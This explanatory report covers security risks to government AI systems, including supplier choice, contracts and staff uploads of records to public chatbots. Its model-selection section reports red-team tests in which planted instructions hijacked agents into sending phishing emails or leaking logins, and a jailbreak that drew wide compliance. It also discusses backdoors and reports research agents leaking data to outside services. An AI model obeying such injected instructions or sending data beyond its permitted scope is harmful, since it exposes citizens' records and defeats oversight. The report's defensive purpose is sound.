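# Security risks to government AI systems, from design to retirement

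## What does a government AI system consist of, and what can go wrong at each stage?

A government AI system is an AI model together with the data, software, accounts, suppliers and staff that a public body relies on to use it. Public bodies use these systems to process benefit claims, summarise medical records, support police work, analyse intelligence and draft office correspondence. The model is often a commercial product that runs in a company's cloud, while the records it draws on stay on the public body's own servers. Any of these parts can fail or come under attack, including those that have nothing to do with AI.

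*Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), written by consultants and academics for Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), separates AI-specific weaknesses from ordinary software ones. A weakness is AI-specific if it exists only because the system uses AI, and machine learning in particular, and ordinary if it would remain with the AI removed. For example, training data that an attacker has tampered with is an AI-specific weakness, while an out-of-date server that lets a stranger run commands on it is an ordinary one. A government system usually has both kinds, and an intruder can succeed by exploiting a single weakness of either kind.

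### The parts

Much government AI now runs on a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers train the model by running vast amounts of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called model weights, to improve the predictions. The weights determine how the model behaves, and because they are stored in ordinary files, someone with access can copy or change them. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that fits a trained model to one job using a narrower set of examples, such as an agency's past decision letters. Simpler systems, such as those that score tax returns for likely fraud, don't write text, but they get their weights from past data in much the same way.

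A prompt is the text that goes into a model for a single request. Besides the user's question, it usually contains standing instructions from whoever runs the system, earlier turns of the conversation, and any relevant documents. The model receives all of this as one stretch of text. *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), which Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) wrote for public bodies, warns that models cannot reliably tell legitimate instructions from malicious content in the data they process.

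Those documents usually get into the prompt by retrieval, which means looking up documents and placing them in the model's input. The model can then answer questions about an agency's records without having been trained on them. The request travels through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format that one program uses to request something from another. A system that carries out actions through software tools, such as sending a letter or changing a record, rather than only producing text, is called an agent.

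GenAI.mil, the US Defense Department's in-house AI platform, has most of these parts. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) lists chat, file uploads, retrieval from user-supplied documents, access to web content and stored chat histories among its features. Sensitive material accumulates in the uploads and histories, and web access brings in text written by strangers. Japan has a similar platform, GENAI, for its civil servants. The diagram in the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* shows four layers on the government cloud, with the staff-facing interface on top.

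### One request, followed from desk to model and back

An agency can also use a hybrid deployment, which splits the system between the agency's own servers and one or more commercial clouds. Suppose a benefits agency has 4,000 staff, keeps 2 million case files on its own servers and takes in 10,000 documents a day. Its claims assistant calls a language model in a commercial cloud. A caseworker wants to know whether a claimant has sent proof of rent for March.

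1. The caseworker signs in and types the question.
2. The assistant's software, which runs on an agency server, searches the claimant's file. It gets into the file store through a service account, an account that software uses in place of a person.
3. The software puts together a prompt from the agency's standing instructions, the question and a few passages from scanned letters.
4. It sends the prompt through the API to the agency's tenant, the agency's separated area within the shared cloud service. A secret key goes with the request as proof of where it came from.
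5. In the cloud, a model server (the software that receives requests, runs the model and returns its answers) processes the prompt and sends back a reply.
6. The agency's software shows the reply to the caseworker and writes both question and answer to a log.

If the assistant were an agent, the reply might also contain a request for an action, such as sending the claimant a reminder. The agency's software would carry out the action and return the result to the model. This cycle might repeat many times before the caseworker saw anything.

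Even the plain version copies the claimant's rent details from the case file into the agency's log, probably into a chat history, and possibly into records that the cloud company keeps, depending on its settings and the contract. The service account has to open any file that any caseworker might ask about, so unless someone has narrowed its rights, it can reach all 2 million files. Only a check in the assistant's software then stops a caseworker from seeing a neighbour's file.

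The invented agency's 10,000 documents a day add up to 2.5 million over a year of 250 working days, more than the number of case files. People outside the agency, such as claimants, landlords, employers and doctors, write most of them. Anybody can write to a benefits office, and whatever they write may end up in a prompt.

### How much governments use AI

The fullest public count comes from the United States, where most federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* gives 3,611 uses for 2025, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, puts the rise at 69%.

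The difference comes from the starting point. On 17 December 2024, the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), compiled by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. After further submissions, OMB's updated version, the *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies by 23 January 2025. The increase from 2,133 to 3,611 is 69%. The later base is better because it includes agencies that had not reported by mid-December.

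Even 69% overstates the growth in actual use. NASA's count rose from 18 uses to 425, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that a spokeswoman attributed the jump to changed reporting, not a major change in what NASA does. Leaving NASA out of both years reduces the rise to about 51%. Brookings researcher Valerie Wirtschafter told FedScoop that the overall growth probably reflects both better reporting and new uses, as well as NASA's increase.

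A "use case" is also an odd unit for measuring risk, because an early research prototype counts as one and a chatbot for a whole department may too. OMB's deputy director said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, FedScoop reported. The inventory also includes systems at every stage from planning to retirement. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) finds that only 1,818 of the 3,611 use cases have reached a pilot or full deployment, and FedScoop reports that roughly 9% have already been retired.

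It leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The Pentagon instead publishes user numbers for GenAI.mil, which have climbed quickly. Roughly 80,000 people in the department used generative AI before the platform opened in December 2025. The Department of War (2026), as the department is now called, reported over 1.6 million users in June 2026, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million at the start of July. Two different figures appeared within days of each other in late September. In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026), a senior official cited 1.7 million users out of 3 million personnel, with about half a million using AI nearly every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave the higher figure. The 1.7 million figure is the same as July's,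 which suggests that it was out of date.

Other governments' AI programs are smaller or at an earlier stage. Canada's first federal register lists over 400 systems from 42 institutions, ranging from early research to full operation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Japan opened GENAI to about 100,000 government employees on 29 May 2026 and plans to reach around 180,000, according to the Digital Agency's *Launch of Large-Scale Pilot Project for “Government AI GENAI”* (2026). South Korea's science ministry has set up a team of young officials to build agents in-house and rely less on outside suppliers.

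### What sets governments apart, and who attacks them

Companies and governments run the same models on the same clouds and face many of the same attacks. The stakes differ mainly because of the data governments hold and the services they have to keep running.

People cannot refuse to give a government their records the way they can avoid a shop they distrust. To claim a benefit, for example, they must hand over income, household and often health details to the one body that pays it. Agencies already use AI around such records. Brookings counts 17 uses at the US Social Security Administration that support service delivery and benefits processing, just over half of that agency's total, and 166 health and medical uses at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

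Governments also hold classified material, some of which belongs to other governments or international organizations. NCSC-IE lists EU and NATO information among the assets at risk in Irish public bodies, so a leak from one of those bodies could expose another country's secrets. Harper reports that the Pentagon, which now runs GenAI.mil on its unclassified network, intends to put leading commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks too.

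A government agency must keep providing its service when its software fails. The American property company Zillow could close its home-buying business in 2021 after a pricing model led it to overpay for houses, but the invented benefits agency cannot stop paying benefits. If its claims assistant fails, claimants still need their money on the usual day. Staff must then go back to reading files by hand, which will work only if enough of them still know how.

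Attackers differ in means and motive. State-aligned groups and their proxies tend to have money, skill and patience, and may want to gather intelligence, cause disruption or gain access they can use later. Cybercriminals want money, which they can make by defrauding a benefits agency, extorting it or selling its records. Hacktivists act for a cause and often want publicity.

Insiders already have access. NCSC-IE's definition covers current and former employees and contractors, including people who mean no harm. A caseworker who pastes a claimant's medical letter into a free chatbot to meet a deadline has sent it outside the organisation. This is an example of shadow AI, the use of AI tools that the organisation has not approved. Contractors add to the number of insiders. Brookings found that they were involved in 72% of the fully deployed US government AI uses whose developers are on record.

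### Three properties and four families of risk

Security specialists judge harm against three properties of a system. Confidentiality means that only people and programs with permission can see the information. Integrity means that the system's data and behavior change only when someone with authority changes them. Availability means that the system works when people need it.

Integrity failures in AI systems can be hard to detect. Staff at the invented agency would notice an outage within minutes. But if an attacker altered the claims assistant to overlook one kind of evidence, it would still produce fluent answers, most of them correct, and its errors would look like ordinary mistakes.

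The risks themselves fall into four families:

- **Data exposure**: sensitive information reaches people who should not have it, through an attack or through everyday use.
- **Service compromise**: someone breaks into the system, or makes it slow, costly or unusable.
- **Integrity threats**: someone tampers with the model, the data behind it or the documents it works from, or its answers go wrong without anyone meaning them to.
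- **Hybrid weaknesses**: trouble starts at the join between the agency's servers and the cloud, in the accounts, keys and connections that link them.

The families overlap. Data exposure affects confidentiality and integrity threats affect integrity, but a break-in can damage confidentiality, integrity and availability at once. A stolen service-account key can do the same. It is a hybrid weakness by origin, but it could lead to any of the other kinds of threat.

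### The five stages

NCSC-IE divides a system's life into design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life, and lists the main risks at each stage. The table sorts these risks into the four families. The sorting is a judgement, because NCSC-IE does not use these families and several of its entries could fit more than one column. A dash means that no NCSC-IE entry belongs mainly in that cell.

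| Stage | Data exposure | Service compromise | Integrity threats | Hybrid weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Unmanaged use of outside AI tools | No AI threat model | Insecure choice and purchase of tools | Unclear governance and roles |
| Development | Leaks of sensitive data | Weak links in the supply chain; insecure training environments | Data poisoning; poor test data; too little testing; unprotected models; weak records of where data and models came from | — |
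| Deployment | Exposed APIs and user interfaces | Unbounded consumption | — | Weak identity and access management; insecure integration and networking |
| Maintenance | Data leaks | Slow patching; attempted intrusions | Little AI-specific monitoring; unintended or inappropriate outputs | — |
| End of life | Unsecured retired models and datasets; leftover logs and outputs | — | — | — |

A threat model is an analysis of who might attack a system, how, and what they would gain; it is not an AI model. Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in the data a model learns from. Unbounded consumption means that nothing limits how many requests a system will process, so an attacker or a faulty program can use up its capacity or run up an enormous bill.

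Risks can exist even where the table has a dash. For example, NCSC-IE's stage list has no separate entry for prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, but NCSC-IE discusses it at length elsewhere and two of its deployment case studies are about it. The hybrid column has few entries because NCSC-IE lists hybrid systems' problems under identity, integration and suppliers. Developers at the invented agency would build the link to the cloud during development, and a mistake they made in it would still be there years later.

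The boundaries between stages are partly convention. DSIT's assessment has only four stages, with none for end of life, and it puts data gathering under design, while NCSC-IE puts it under development. An agency that buys a finished model also skips much of what both describe, because the supplier has already trained it, perhaps years earlier and in another country. "Development" at the agency then consists of connecting the model to the records, writing its standing instructions and testing the result. Stages also repeat. When a supplier replaces a model with a newer version, the agency has to test again, whether or not anyone has planned for it.

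NCSC-IE illustrates the risks at each stage with five invented scenarios. In the design scenario, consultants choose a model on cost and performance, and it turns out to slant a foreign ministry's analysis towards another state's interests, though there may be no attacker. In the next two, state-sponsored intruders get into the development environment of a hospital's diagnostic tool, and a criminal hijacks the agents that handle tax refunds. In the last two, a disgruntled employee feeds false consumption figures to an electricity grid's forecasting system, and spies alter a water-monitoring system that is waiting to be switched off. NCSC-IE also cites real cases, but they come from companies, a charity and research projects, and none is a breach of a government AI system. An agency can therefore use the list of stages to decide where to look for problems, but not to estimate how often each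 one happens.

A weakness introduced at one stage may cause harm at a later one. At the invented agency, for example, suppose nobody decides during design how much of the file store the claims assistant needs. A developer gives its service account access to everything because that makes testing easier. After deployment, an attacker who gets the key can read all 2 million files, and nobody notices during maintenance because the account normally makes large numbers of file requests. Five years later, the agency replaces the assistant and switches it off, but the account still works.

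## Which risks are set by the choice of model and supplier?

The problem with the invented agency's leftover service account began at the design stage, when nobody asked how much of the file store the claims assistant needed. Threat modelling means asking such questions before buying or building anything. The team lists what the system holds that needs protecting, who might want it, where they could get in, and the worst that could happen if they did. For each entry, the agency changes the design, pays for a safeguard, accepts the risk or drops the idea.

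NCSC-IE suggests starting from six kinds of asset: data, access controls, infrastructure (including the models), agents, working processes and suppliers. A first sketch for the invented claims assistant, which is not an agent, could look like this:

| Asset | Who might go after it | Way in | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million case files | Criminals, foreign spies, a nosy caseworker | The service account, or the assistant's own search | Mass theft of income and health details |
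| Correct decisions on claims | Dishonest claimants or landlords | The 10,000 documents that arrive each day | Staff pay false claims or refuse genuine ones |
| API key and cloud tenant | Criminals | A developer's laptop, or the supplier's support staff | A stranger reads prompts and runs up the bill |
| The model's behaviour | A hostile state, or an intruder at the supplier | An update that the agency did not ask for | Answers shift slightly across thousands of cases |
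| Continued access to the model | Nobody in particular | A contract dispute, a price rise or a government order | The assistant stops, and staff are out of practice |

An ordinary IT security review would probably find the case files and the API key. It could easily miss the incoming letters, because most software only stores letters, while a language model may act on what is written in them. It would probably also miss the last row, which doesn't involve a break-in.

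In NCSC-IE's fictional example of a foreign ministry, consultants compared AI models on cost and performance. A threat model would have listed foreign states as interested parties, giving the ministry a reason to test the AI model's answers about those states before choosing it. Timing also matters because an agency can't easily change where a supplier keeps prompts, or for how long, after signing a contract, whereas it can narrow a service account's rights at any point.

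### Who holds the data, the weights and the power to change the model

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Buy versus Build an LLM*, set out the ways a government can get a language model, from paying per request to training one from nothing. Their framework covers cost, local languages and national strategy as well as security. For security, most of the difference comes down to who controls what:

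| Choice | Where the data go | Who holds the weights | Who can change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial model through an API | To the supplier | The supplier | The supplier |
| Dedicated copy of a commercial model | Can stay inside a government-approved cloud | The supplier, or the agency under licence | The supplier, but not unexpectedly |
| Open-weight model run by the agency | Stay with the agency | The agency has its own copy | The agency |
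| Model the state builds | Stay with the state, if it also runs the model | The public body or company that built it | That body or company |

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

The API is the quickest way to start and needs almost no hardware, but the agency relies on the supplier for security and availability and has to send data outside its own network. A dedicated copy removes some of that exposure, although Lu and colleagues note that it costs more than an API when usage is low.

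With an open-weight model, nobody outside the agency can alter its copy or switch it off. The agency also takes over work the supplier would have done, such as securing the model server and deciding when to move to a newer model. Most models sold as "open source" come without full details of their training, so the agency can inspect every number in the model file and still not know which documents the model was trained on.

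Building from scratch gives a state control over the training data and the values in the model, but may be too expensive. State-backed models include Singapore's SEA-LION, which covers Southeast Asian languages, and Switzerland's Apertus. Several of the framework's authors worked on such projects, so they know the practical problems but are not neutral about building. A state is also made up of separate organisations, so if a national laboratory trained the model, the invented benefits agency would still be a customer, with much the same questions about updates and support as it would have for a company.

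Many governments mix these approaches. SkillsFuture Singapore, a public training agency, uses retrieval with a purchased model to analyse 30,000 customer cases a quarter. Lu and colleagues count this as a way of keeping data under national control, but only because both the records and the running model sit in a controlled environment. The invented claims assistant also uses retrieval, but it sends passages from case files to a commercial cloud, so it does not qualify. An agency could copy the retrieval from the Singapore system without the controlled environment that protects the data.

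France and Germany announced another mixture in November 2025. The French company Mistral supplies the models and the German company SAP supplies the business software. The whole system runs in European data centres, and a board of European nationals oversees it. Whichever route a government takes, Lu and colleagues advise spreading purchases across suppliers, including purchases of chips and energy.

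### Models from rival states

An agency that wants to run a strong model on its own servers will soon come across Chinese ones. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has evaluated several of them, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

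Critics of these models often conflate three concerns: that the answers favour the Chinese state, that outsiders can easily manipulate the model, and that somebody has planted hidden behaviour in it. An agency needs different evidence to assess each concern.

#### Bias

*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The researchers, from Taiwan AI Labs and Taiwan's National Defense University, used a model to turn each of 1,200 Chinese-language news stories into an open question without names, places or dates. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high both answered every question in Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China), Traditional Chinese (used in Taiwan) and English, producing 7,200 answers. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, then judged whether each answer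 contained Chinese state propaganda or anti-US sentiment.

| Language | Propaganda, DeepSeek-R1 | Propaganda, o3-mini-high | Anti-US, DeepSeek-R1 | Anti-US, o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 6.83% | 4.83% | 5.00% | 0% |
| Traditional Chinese | 2.42% | 1.58% | 2.42% | 0% |
| English | 0.08% | 0.17% | 0.42% | 0% |

The difference in anti-US sentiment is clear in both Simplified and Traditional Chinese. The difference in propaganda is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In Traditional Chinese it is 29 flagged answers against 19, which could be chance, and in English DeepSeek-R1 had one flagged answer and o3-mini-high had two. The rates were much higher on international relations, where GPT-4o flagged 23% of DeepSeek-R1's Simplified Chinese answers and 17% of o3-mini-high's.

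The threshold for the propaganda label was low, since a score of 1 out of 3 on any of five measures was enough. One person checked a sample of the labels and rejected about a fifth of those that marked DeepSeek-R1's answers as propaganda. The only comparison model came from the same company as the judge. NCSC-IE overstates the result when it cites the study as evidence of "anti-western bias" compared with models from democratic countries, because Huang and colleagues used one comparison model and measured sentiment only about the United States.

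CAISI found a similar dependence on language in another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. In its evaluation, published in December 2025, the model's answers agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% in English.

The risk from this kind of slant depends on the job. An English-speaking benefits office that asks a model whether a claimant has sent proof of rent faces little risk. A foreign ministry whose analysts work in Chinese faces more, and should test the exact model it plans to use by asking it about the subjects the ministry covers.

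#### Weak security

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones. CAISI ran the models as agents in a simulated workplace and planted malicious instructions to draw them away from their tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents built on leading US models. Some sent phishing emails or passed on users' login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

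CAISI has a stake in how US models compare, since its tasks include advancing American leadership in AI. The Commerce Secretary announced the results by declaring that American AI dominates. CAISI's later evaluations are easier to trust because they are less flattering to US companies. In 2025 it found that one comparable US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best, but by May 2026 CAISI (2026) found the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

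The security gap has narrowed too. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and other models by hiding attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, using whichever of 31 public attacks worked best against each model. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used an automated system to develop attacks against each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one route of attack. Still, the 2025 evidence that Chinese models are easy to hijack came from particular DeepSeek models, and an agency choosing a model today needs results for the version it would run.

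CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. An agency that used Z.ai's API instead might see different results, and it would be sending case details to a company in Beijing. An agency that ran the weights itself would avoid that transfer, but it would still be exposed to any slant or weakness in the model.

Some official tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American institutes, tested how well the Chinese model Kimi K3 could attack a simulated company network. The result matters for national security, but it doesn't show whether an agency can safely give Kimi K3 access to its files.

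#### Deliberate tampering

An agency can't tell from bias scores and hijacking rates whether someone has tampered with a model. A backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present) could leave both unchanged. The agency would need evidence about who trained the model, on what data, and whether the agency's copy matches the one the developer released.

Bias is also poor evidence of intent. OpenAI's model produced flagged answers in Simplified Chinese at about 70% of DeepSeek-R1's rate, presumably without anyone at OpenAI intending it. A simpler explanation is that models absorb the slant of the Chinese text they are trained on. DeepSeek-R1's higher rate and its anti-US answers could come from different training text, deliberate tuning or both, and the experiment can't show which.

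### What the contract has to settle

When an agency buys access to a model through an API, it can't see what happens on the supplier's side, so much of its protection depends on the contract. Five terms matter most for security.

The contract determines whether the supplier may train on the agency's data. A useful clause covers prompts, answers, uploaded files and staff feedback. Feedback is included because a caseworker who reports a bad answer may include the claimant's details.

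The longer a supplier keeps prompts, the more text there is to steal. If the invented assistant read every incoming document and its supplier kept prompts for 30 working days, the supplier would hold text from 300,000 documents at any time. The contract should also name who at the supplier can read that text.

An agency needs notice of model changes so that it can rerun its tests before caseworkers rely on the new version. Ideally it can stay on the old version until the tests are finished. Incident reporting needs a deadline and needs to cover the supplier's subcontractors. Exit terms should provide for the return and deletion of data and a period in which the old and new services run side by side. They should also specify who keeps any fine-tuned version, since the agency may have paid for the work but have no right to the weights.

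In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-22 directs agencies to bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public agency data without explicit consent. It also directs them to seek protection against lock-in, such as the ability to move data and models elsewhere. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems. According to NIST's news listing, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central buyer, to support AI evaluation during procurement.

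Irish public bodies buy under EU law. Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to have a written contract with any company that processes personal data on their behalf. The company may act only on the body's documented instructions and must delete or return the data at the end. Under Article 33, it must also report a breach without undue delay. Neither article covers changes to a model, so a public body has to negotiate terms for those itself. NCSC-IE notes that the EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cyber security throughout their lives. However, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

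### Losing a supplier by government order

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began over another contract term, the limits on what the customer may use the model for. Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025 that allowed national security work but prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

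Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events described in the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply chain risk. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

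The "supply-chain risk" label is unusual for an American company. According to Croxton (2026) in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, it more typically goes to firms suspected of ties to hostile governments.

The Pentagon's case rests on the supplier's power to change the model. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing authorised functions. The passage does not accuse Anthropic of having done so. A military that can't inspect or freeze a model it depends on has some reason to worry about the people who can alter it, even if it trusts their motives.

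Anthropic argues that the government is punishing it for refusing a contract term. In its petition for a rehearing, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company objects that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also complains that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

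The courts have split, partly because the Pentagon relied on two separate legal designations. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found one to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a 2018 procurement security law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely. The Pentagon can exclude Claude until the court acts.

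The ban also stops contractors from using Claude for Pentagon work, so any tool they supply that contains Claude needs a different model. The 180 days ran out on 2 September, but three weeks later Huamani wrote that the ruling let the Pentagon "continue to remove" Claude, which suggests that the removal was not finished.

If the invented benefits agency had to replace its model, staff would need to point the software at a new address, rewrite the standing instructions they had adjusted to how the old model behaved, and repeat every test. They would probably also have to redo any fine-tuning. An agency that had kept a second model tested and under contract could switch in much less time.

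Governments outside the United States can lose a supplier because of a US decision they have no say in. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to citizens in June 2026, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. An open-weight model on an agency's own servers would keep running despite a foreign order like that. It would not protect the agency against an order from its own government, which can ban a downloaded model as easily as a rented one.

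## How does sensitive data leave through ordinary use?

An agency's contract with a supplier protects only the data that goes to that supplier. When a caseworker pastes a claimant's medical letter into a free chatbot, the agency has no agreement with the chatbot's owner, so the terms that apply are those the caseworker accepted when opening the account. This kind of leak can happen without an attacker, and so can a leak inside an agency, when an approved assistant shows staff files that nobody meant them to see.

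### Where an uploaded file goes

Suppose a caseworker at the invented benefits agency has a spreadsheet of 300 overdue claims and wants to see the urgent ones first. She uploads the spreadsheet to a public chatbot from a personal account.

The supplier stores the file alongside her chat history. The agency can't open that history, search it or delete anything from it, and she keeps the account if she changes jobs. The file's text also goes into the prompt for her question, and the supplier may log it again there. Depending on the supplier's policy, its staff may also be able to read it.

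An AI provider may keep a chat after the user deletes it. In May 2025, a US court handling The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats that users had deleted. The requirement lasted until late September and did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise.

The spreadsheet may also end up in training data. OpenAI trains partly on consumer users' material unless they opt out, but not on enterprise customers' records, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI's Rogue AI Agents Leaked 53 ChatGPT Images* (2026). The company says it first removes names, contact details and metadata, but three insiders warned that some identifying details may survive. Such details could easily remain in a list of benefit claims, because a rare illness and a small town may be enough to identify someone.

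Training data can leak before it is used to train a model. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its research environment had wrongly sent training and evaluation data to outside services. Most of the data did not come from users, but in 53 cases the agents had posted images that people had uploaded. OpenAI would not say whether the images showed real people. An agency whose enterprise contract kept its files out of training would probably have avoided this leak. The next section covers whether outsiders can extract training text from a finished model.

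Business and government versions of a chatbot differ from the public one mainly in who controls the data. The details vary by contract, but the usual differences look like this:

| | Personal account on a public chatbot | Business or government version |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Consumer terms that the employee accepted | A contract with the agency |
| Training | Often allowed unless the user opts out | Usually ruled out |
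| Chat history | Only the employee can open or delete it | Administrators can usually search it and set how long it lasts |
| Location | Wherever the supplier keeps consumer data | Often a government-approved cloud or the agency's own network |
| Reading by the supplier's staff | Whatever the supplier's policy allows | Whatever the contract allows |

On screen the two can look almost identical, so an employee in a hurry has little to remind her which one she is using.

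*Data breach*, a page on the Dutch government's business website, tells employers that a breach can occur when staff use personal data in generative AI models. *Dutch DPA warns employers of AI data breaches*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, explains that this is because the chatbot's owner gains access to information it had no authority to see. A public body may therefore have to report an upload even if nobody at the supplier looks at the file.

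### The acting head of CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends the US government's civilian networks. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, according to four officials who spoke to Politico. None of the documents was classified, but they were marked "for official use only", which restricts the public release of sensitive material.

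At the time, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes CISA, blocked ChatGPT for most of its staff. Its own chatbot, DHSChat, was set up to keep whatever staff typed on federal networks. Three of the officials said that Gottumukkala asked for special permission to use ChatGPT soon after he arrived in May. Security sensors detected the uploads in August, with several alerts in the first week. Senior DHS officials then began reviewing whether the uploads had harmed government security or broken policy, and Gottumukkala met some of them to go over what he had uploaded. No conclusions from the review were public when the story broke in January 2026.

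CISA's spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, said that Gottumukkala "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place", that the use was short-term and limited, and that he last used it in mid-July. Hansen, a reporter at the trade publication MeriTalk, pointed out that this date does not fit with alerts in early August. The sensors might have flagged older traffic late, or one of the accounts may be wrong. In her statement, as TechRepublic and Hansen quote it, McCarthy does not deny the uploads or explain what the "controls" were. If the officials are right, the controls raised an alarm but did not stop the files from leaving.

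On 5 February 2026, Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to Gottumukkala asking for a list of the documents and a copy of the review. He also asked whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files. That question matters more for protecting the data than the dispute over dates, because an internal review does not remove a copy from another company's servers.

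If CISA is right that it had approved the use, this was not strictly shadow AI. The documents still went to the same place they would have gone from an unapproved account.

### Flood victims' records in New South Wales

The New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state agency, runs a programme that helps owners of flood-damaged homes sell, repair or relocate them. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker uploaded one of the programme's spreadsheets to ChatGPT. The spreadsheet held personal information on 2,031 people, according to the agency's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*. The information included names, addresses, dates of birth and some sensitive health details, but no passport, driver's licence or tax file numbers.

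*New details emerge on RA data breach* (Butcher, 2026) reports further details from a state budget hearing. The worker, a contractor, had downloaded the file from one of the programme's Salesforce systems and uploaded it to a personal ChatGPT account, against government IT policy. The authority's monitoring detected the file but could not establish exactly what it contained. The contractor at first handed over the wrong files, so the authority had to ask several times and bring in forensic specialists. The responsible minister received formal notice on 7 July. Affected residents learned of the breach in October, about seven months after the upload.

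With an agency-controlled account, an administrator could probably have opened the chat history and found the spreadsheet within a day. Because the account was personal, answering a simple question took months of work.

The NSW Reconstruction Authority has found no evidence that anyone else has accessed the data or that it is online. But an entry the authority added to its public register in March 2026 lists the period the information was available as "Ongoing", most likely because it can't confirm that every copy is gone.

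Since then it has restricted manual downloads from core systems, blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools and expanded staff training. The download limit may prove the most useful of these, because a worker who can't download 12,000 rows to a laptop can't send them to ChatGPT or email them home.

Monitoring software detected both the American and the Australian uploads, but other public bodies may lack it. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, argue that most public bodies can't detect such data flows, though they offer no count. If they are right, the known cases are a poor guide to how often this happens. The Dutch city of Eindhoven has also reported a leak after employees put personal data into public AI tools. Westhoeve (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, describes the leak's scope and impact as unclear.

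### Files that staff could always open but never found

Many offices now have an assistant that searches email and shared folders to answer questions. It normally has the same access rights as the person asking, so it should never reveal a file that person couldn't open. The weakness is that in most organisations these rights are far looser than anyone intends.

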